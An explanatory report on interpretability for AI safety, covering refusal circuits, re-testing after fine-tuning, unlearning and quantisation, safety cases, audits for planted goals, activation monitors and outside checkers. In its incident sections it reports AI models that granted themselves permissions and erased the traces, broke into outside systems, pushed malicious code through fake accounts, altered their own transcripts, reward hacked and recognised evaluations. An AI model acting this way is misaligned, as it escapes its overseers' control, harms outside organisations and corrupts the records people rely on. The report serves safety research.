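Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, also doubts that interpretability will ever support a guarantee such as "this model isn't deceptive", because models are too complex and messy. The post still describes ambitious work as one bet among several, and recommends that researchers judge it by its results on practical tasks.

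Anthropic announced its own change a year later, on 3 December 2026, and emphasized problems that had already occurred more heavily. Its models and others had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models put less of their reasoning into words, developers will need some way to examine the rest, even if the available methods are imperfect.

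Some researchers think the change of course is a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that major scientific advances usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third thought the failure of full reverse engineering had been foreseeable for years.

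Both laboratories had limited staff and had to choose between projects, and neither's argument depends on showing that circuits can't be verified. Their decisions are good evidence that explaining a whole model won't be possible soon, but weaker evidence about whether engineers could verify one important circuit.

### The case that networks are already legible

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes the most optimistic case for understanding whole models. Besides the neuron counts given earlier, it offers a different explanation of why neurons seem to respond to unrelated patterns. Cammarata calls it "recursive generalization": a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron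 only in its final state might think the network had combined two patterns at random.

The difference matters because researchers could not guess random combinations but can trace a history of growth. Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first convinced many people of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it from them. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

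Estimates of neuron interpretability have risen sharply since 2023. That year, raters at Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In the recent audits of Qwen3-32B, about 2–4% of neuron poles were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a later paper. These studies used different models and standards, so some of the increase comes from how people scored the neurons.

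Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. The same summary cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be correct, because a researcher can know what nearly every neuron in a model responds to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Tigges and colleagues' follow-up narrows this gap by tracing which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. But it mostly tests neurons one at a time, and a safety engineer also needs to know whether a set of well-described neurons accounts for the whole behaviour.

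### What this means for a few critical circuits

Explaining one circuit is a much smaller job than explaining a model, but it doesn't avoid every obstacle to the same extent.

| Obstacle | Does studying only one circuit help? |
|---|---|
| Dictionary error | Yes, since engineers can use neurons or measure the error on that behaviour |
| Number of components | Probably, for narrow behaviours |
| Backups and other routes | Not much, because they can be anywhere in the model |
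| Changing attention | Partly, if only a few heads matter |
| Long tasks | Only if the decision happens at points that engineers can identify |
| Analyst time | Yes, and more so as AI agents improve |

Backups are the biggest problem for a narrow approach, since engineers have to search the whole model to find every route to a refusal or around one. A complete set of neuron descriptions would help even if nobody understood how most of the neurons interact, because an AI could search the descriptions for anything related to harm. If 90% of the neurons in a 100-neuron circuit had one main function, about ten would still need closer study, a manageable number. But Cammarata's evidence doesn't show how many neurons a refusal circuit in a large model would contain, or whether their descriptions would stay accurate under attack.

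The DeepMind team's successes support the claim that steering along one direction can reliably change a behaviour without anyone knowing all the components involved. That may be enough to build a useful safeguard, but it doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce the same behaviour. Gao and colleagues come closest to describing every component in a circuit, though only in small models and on tasks far simpler than refusal.

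The team's preference for measurable tasks could help settle the question. The post describes an exercise in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. A similar exercise could test circuit records. One team would train a large model to refuse a certain kind of request by two separate routes. A second team would have to document both routes and predict which disguised requests the model would fail to refuse and what would happen if either route failed. If the second team regularly missed a route that the first had trained into the model, engineers would have little reason to trust a record of refusal in a model whose routes nobody knows.

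## Re-testing after updates and deciding on release

A circuit record describes one set of weights, but developers change the weights when they fine-tune a model, try to remove dangerous knowledge from it or compress it to save money. After each change, engineers need to know which tests to repeat and whether the old record still counts as evidence for releasing the model.

### What fine-tuning changes

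Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often builds on mechanisms that a model already has. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied the circuit that Llama-7B uses to track which box holds which object. Fine-tuned versions of the model used essentially the same circuit, but it worked better.

In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap similarly found that fine-tuning had reused functions that single neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models contained planted problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) or emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

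If the same is true of refusal, many descriptions in a record will still be accurate after an update, but the circuit may behave differently. For example, fine-tuning could leave the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream almost unchanged, so that the neuron still promotes apologies when it is active, but change which inputs activate it, so that it is no longer active when someone asks about bombs.

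*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the key neurons for safety overlapped substantially with those for helpfulness, and that activating the shared neurons in the way that suits helpfulness made models less safe. An update meant only to make a model more helpful could therefore weaken refusal without adding or removing any components.

The list of components can change too, as it did when Yu and colleagues trained Llama to refuse. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reports that a planted behaviour almost never appeared after one stage of training but appeared in 40–98% of cases after the next, on inputs like those used in training.

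### Unlearning and compression

Unlearning is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap used the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to examine public models that had undergone unlearning. They studied how each family of methods lowered accuracy and whether the models still contained the facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the unlearning generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor.

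When knowledge is hidden rather than deleted, some part of the network has to keep blocking it, much as in refusal. The record for such a model should list the blocking components as well as the pathway that retrieves the facts. If the knowledge is recorded only as gone, a later update could disable those components and bring it back without anyone expecting it.

Compression can have this effect. Quantisation, the most common form, stores each weight with fewer digits. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. They reported in 2024 that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, and that this rose to 83% after quantisation to 4 bits per weight.

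Quantisation can undo unlearning by rounding away small weight changes. Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, and quantisation then rounds it to the nearest 0.1. The result is 0.3, the same as it would have been without the unlearning. Unlearning methods that try to preserve other abilities tend to make small changes like this.

Rounding also adds small errors throughout the network. With a rounding step s, each weight's error lies between −s/2 and s/2. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over that range, a component that multiplies its weights by activities a₁, a₂, … and adds the results has a typical error of

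s √(a₁² + a₂² + …) / √12

With a step of 0.1 and 4,000 activities of 0.1 each, the error is about 0.18. An error of this size in the final score could reverse a refusal that leads by a logit difference of 0.1, but not one that leads by 5. Engineers should therefore start with borderline prompts when they re-test a quantised model.

Distillation is a more drastic form of compression, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may refuse the same requests, but its components don't correspond to those in the old record.

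### Which tests to repeat

Comparing the weights of the listed components before and after an update takes little compute, but it can't show that a record is still valid. A head with unchanged weights behaves differently if its input from earlier layers changes. Training may also have created a new path that produces the behaviour or bypasses it, in a part of the network that the record doesn't mention.

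After any change to the weights, engineers should therefore repeat at least three of the tests described earlier: comparing the circuit's decisions with the model's on new prompts, ablating the circuit, and swapping the main components' activity between prompts. Some changes call for more:

| Change | Additional tests | Result that voids the record |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Borderline prompts | The circuit and the model disagree more often than the record allows |
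| Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | Search for backups | More of the behaviour survives ablation of the circuit than before |
| Safety training or reinforcement learning | New circuit search from scratch | The search finds an important component that the record omits |
| Unlearning | Attempts to recover the knowledge by brief fine-tuning and by quantisation | The knowledge returns, if the record says it is gone |
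| Distillation or a new architecture | All tests, on a new record | Any change of this kind |

If a main component fails a swap test after any of these changes, engineers should treat the record as void. They can still use it as a starting point for a new search, but they shouldn't cite it as evidence.

Suppose the record allows the circuit and the model to disagree on up to 1% of requests. About 300 new prompts without a disagreement support that limit at 95% confidence, by the sampling formula given earlier. If the plan allows for one disagreement, the test needs about 470 prompts.

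Frequent updates require larger tests. If each of 12 monthly updates raised the true rate to just over 1%, the chance that at least one would pass a 300-prompt test is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Keeping that chance below 5% for the whole year takes about 550 prompts per update.

A safety failure that the record predicted doesn't invalidate the record. But engineers have to test the record again after the developer fixes the model, because the fix changes the weights.

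### A safety case that rests on a circuit

A safety case consists of a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model will comply with at most one in 1,000 disguised requests for bomb-making instructions. A short case for this claim, based on a circuit record, might look like this:

| Step | Statement | Evidence | If the circuit is incomplete |
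|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The released weights are the ones engineers tested | File checksums | Still holds |
| 2 | A harm feature is active on at least 99.95% of disguised requests | Known jailbreaks and a search for new ones | Still holds |
| 3 | When the feature is active, the circuit refuses at least 99.95% of the time | Runs of the circuit alone | Still holds |
| 4 | Nothing outside the circuit overrides its refusals | Ablations and searches for other routes | FAILS |
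| 5 | The model complies with at most 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.1% of disguised requests | Steps 1 to 4 | No longer follows |

The sum in step 5 is an upper limit because, if step 4 holds, a request can succeed only when the feature is inactive or when the circuit fails to refuse even though the feature is active.

Engineers can check steps 2 and 3 by sampling, but step 4 is a claim that something doesn't exist anywhere in the network. A targeted search can find gaps that random tests miss, as it did in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A safety case should therefore list the searches engineers ran for step 4, not just report that they found nothing.

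Relying on the circuit also means that this case needs more trials. Steps 2 and 3 each need about 6,000 trials without a failure, whereas the developer could support the same overall claim with 3,000 trials of the whole model. The extra work is worthwhile only if the developer can use the circuit to learn something about disguises that nobody has tried, and that depends heavily on step 4. A developer who can't support step 4 would do better to build the case on tests of the whole model and use the record to choose prompts for those tests.

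Published release arguments do not rely on circuits in this way. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes its main argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims, none about a particular circuit. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment.

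The combined strength of four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a severe problem 30% of the time. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, several lines of evidence could miss the problem together. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own argument, saying that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

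In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and it released the models.

### Looking for a planted goal

Auditing exercises test whether investigators can find a problem that someone has deliberately put in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave the hidden-goal model described earlier to four teams that didn't know what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

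This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped. The successful teams used behavioural tests and searches of the training data as well as dictionary features. Only one team worked without the extra access, so chance or skill may explain part of the difference.

Shone and Dunlap also found that an auditor was better at finding hidden behaviours when it could see which neurons differed between a fine-tuned model and its original. This suits routine re-testing because a developer nearly always has the previous version of its own model. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

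The auditors succeed once they can state the model's planted goal, even if they don't know all the components involved, so their success doesn't verify a circuit.

### Internals in system cards

Anthropic now examines models' internal activity before releasing them. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions of activations to find cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes attempts to measure this unspoken awareness and to inhibit the internal representations behind it. Inhibiting them is useful because if a model behaves worse when it no longer recognises an evaluation, its good behaviour was partly a response to being tested.

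Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a cover-up by the same model. Mythos Preview added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and described this as tidying up. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and the activity was described in text as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic stressed that such cases were extremely rare. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also shows internal signs of knowing that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them.

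### Internals in incident investigations

Internal evidence also helped Anthropic correct an explanation it had already published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents and missed the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

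According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents, in July, relied on what Claude had written in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis alone. For its new analysis, it also used probes, studied the models' activations and resampled the transcripts to see how else they might have continued.

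Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the worst case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models took such actions far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, whereas AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognised the test. If engineers had a tested circuit for recognising evaluations, they could disable it and run the same tasks again, which could help them decide between these explanations.

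Outside investigators of another incident had much less to work with. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how staff from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't patch or ablate any component. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations.

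### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor can also check a model's internal activity while the model runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal in real time. A developer could use such a monitor to stop an agent or alert a person even if the agent's written reasoning showed no sign of cheating.

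A signal that reliably detects a behaviour may have little to do with the mechanism that causes it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from questions that had worked well for detecting backdoors in earlier research did no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

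| Method | What it establishes | Does it verify a circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a concealment feature | A signal is present during a cover-up | No |
| Text descriptions of activations | What an activation seems to represent | No |
| Probes for reward hacking | A signal accompanies the behaviour | No |
| Resampling a transcript | How often the model would act differently from the same point | No |
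| Comparing neurons with an earlier version | Which neurons changed and may matter | No, but it suggests components to test |
| Inhibiting evaluation awareness | Whether the inhibited activity affects behaviour | Partly, since it tests a cause but not the whole circuit |

A monitor may only have to detect a signal. But if an update changes the mechanism and the signal disappears, the monitor could fail silently, so developers should also re-test monitors on known examples after every update.

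### What an outside checker needs

An outside checker needs more than the developer's written record to verify a circuit. Patching and ablating components requires the weights, or software that runs those interventions on the developer's computers. If the record uses dictionary features, the checker also needs the dictionary and the code that trained it. With earlier checkpoints, the checker can see what an update changed. The checker should write at least some of the test prompts and keep them secret until the developer has committed to the record's predictions.

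Training data can help explain where a circuit came from. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, describes how Goodfire used these open models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

The checker needs the full mixture of data, because someone who examined its parts separately could miss a problem. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When the researchers mixed the same kind of examples with four times as many clean ones, the rate rose to 16%. They suggest that the clean data taught the model to associate cheating with the instruction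 instead of with the task.

According to Anthropic, METR's investigation of the Claude incidents is covered by an initial eight-week agreement that gives it access to a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Few outsiders have had this much access to a leading company's models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

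Goodfire's part is the closest to circuit verification. OpenAI says in the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside the company and use its own platform to analyse models' internals. Their main job is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

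The other three assessments concern behaviour and safeguards more than circuits:

| Assessor | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
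| Transluce | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture problems such as deception |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, and the list of what they can use doesn't include weights or activations. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined.

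A reviewer's independence matters as much as their access. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire declined. Interpretability specialists are scarce, so the people best able to check a circuit record may often have financial ties to a developer or its competitors.

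Developers could allow a useful check without publishing their weights. A checker could run the tests on the developer's premises and publish the claim it tested, the number of prompts, the number of wrong predictions and how much of the behaviour survived ablation. These figures would not reveal how to build the model or get round its refusals.
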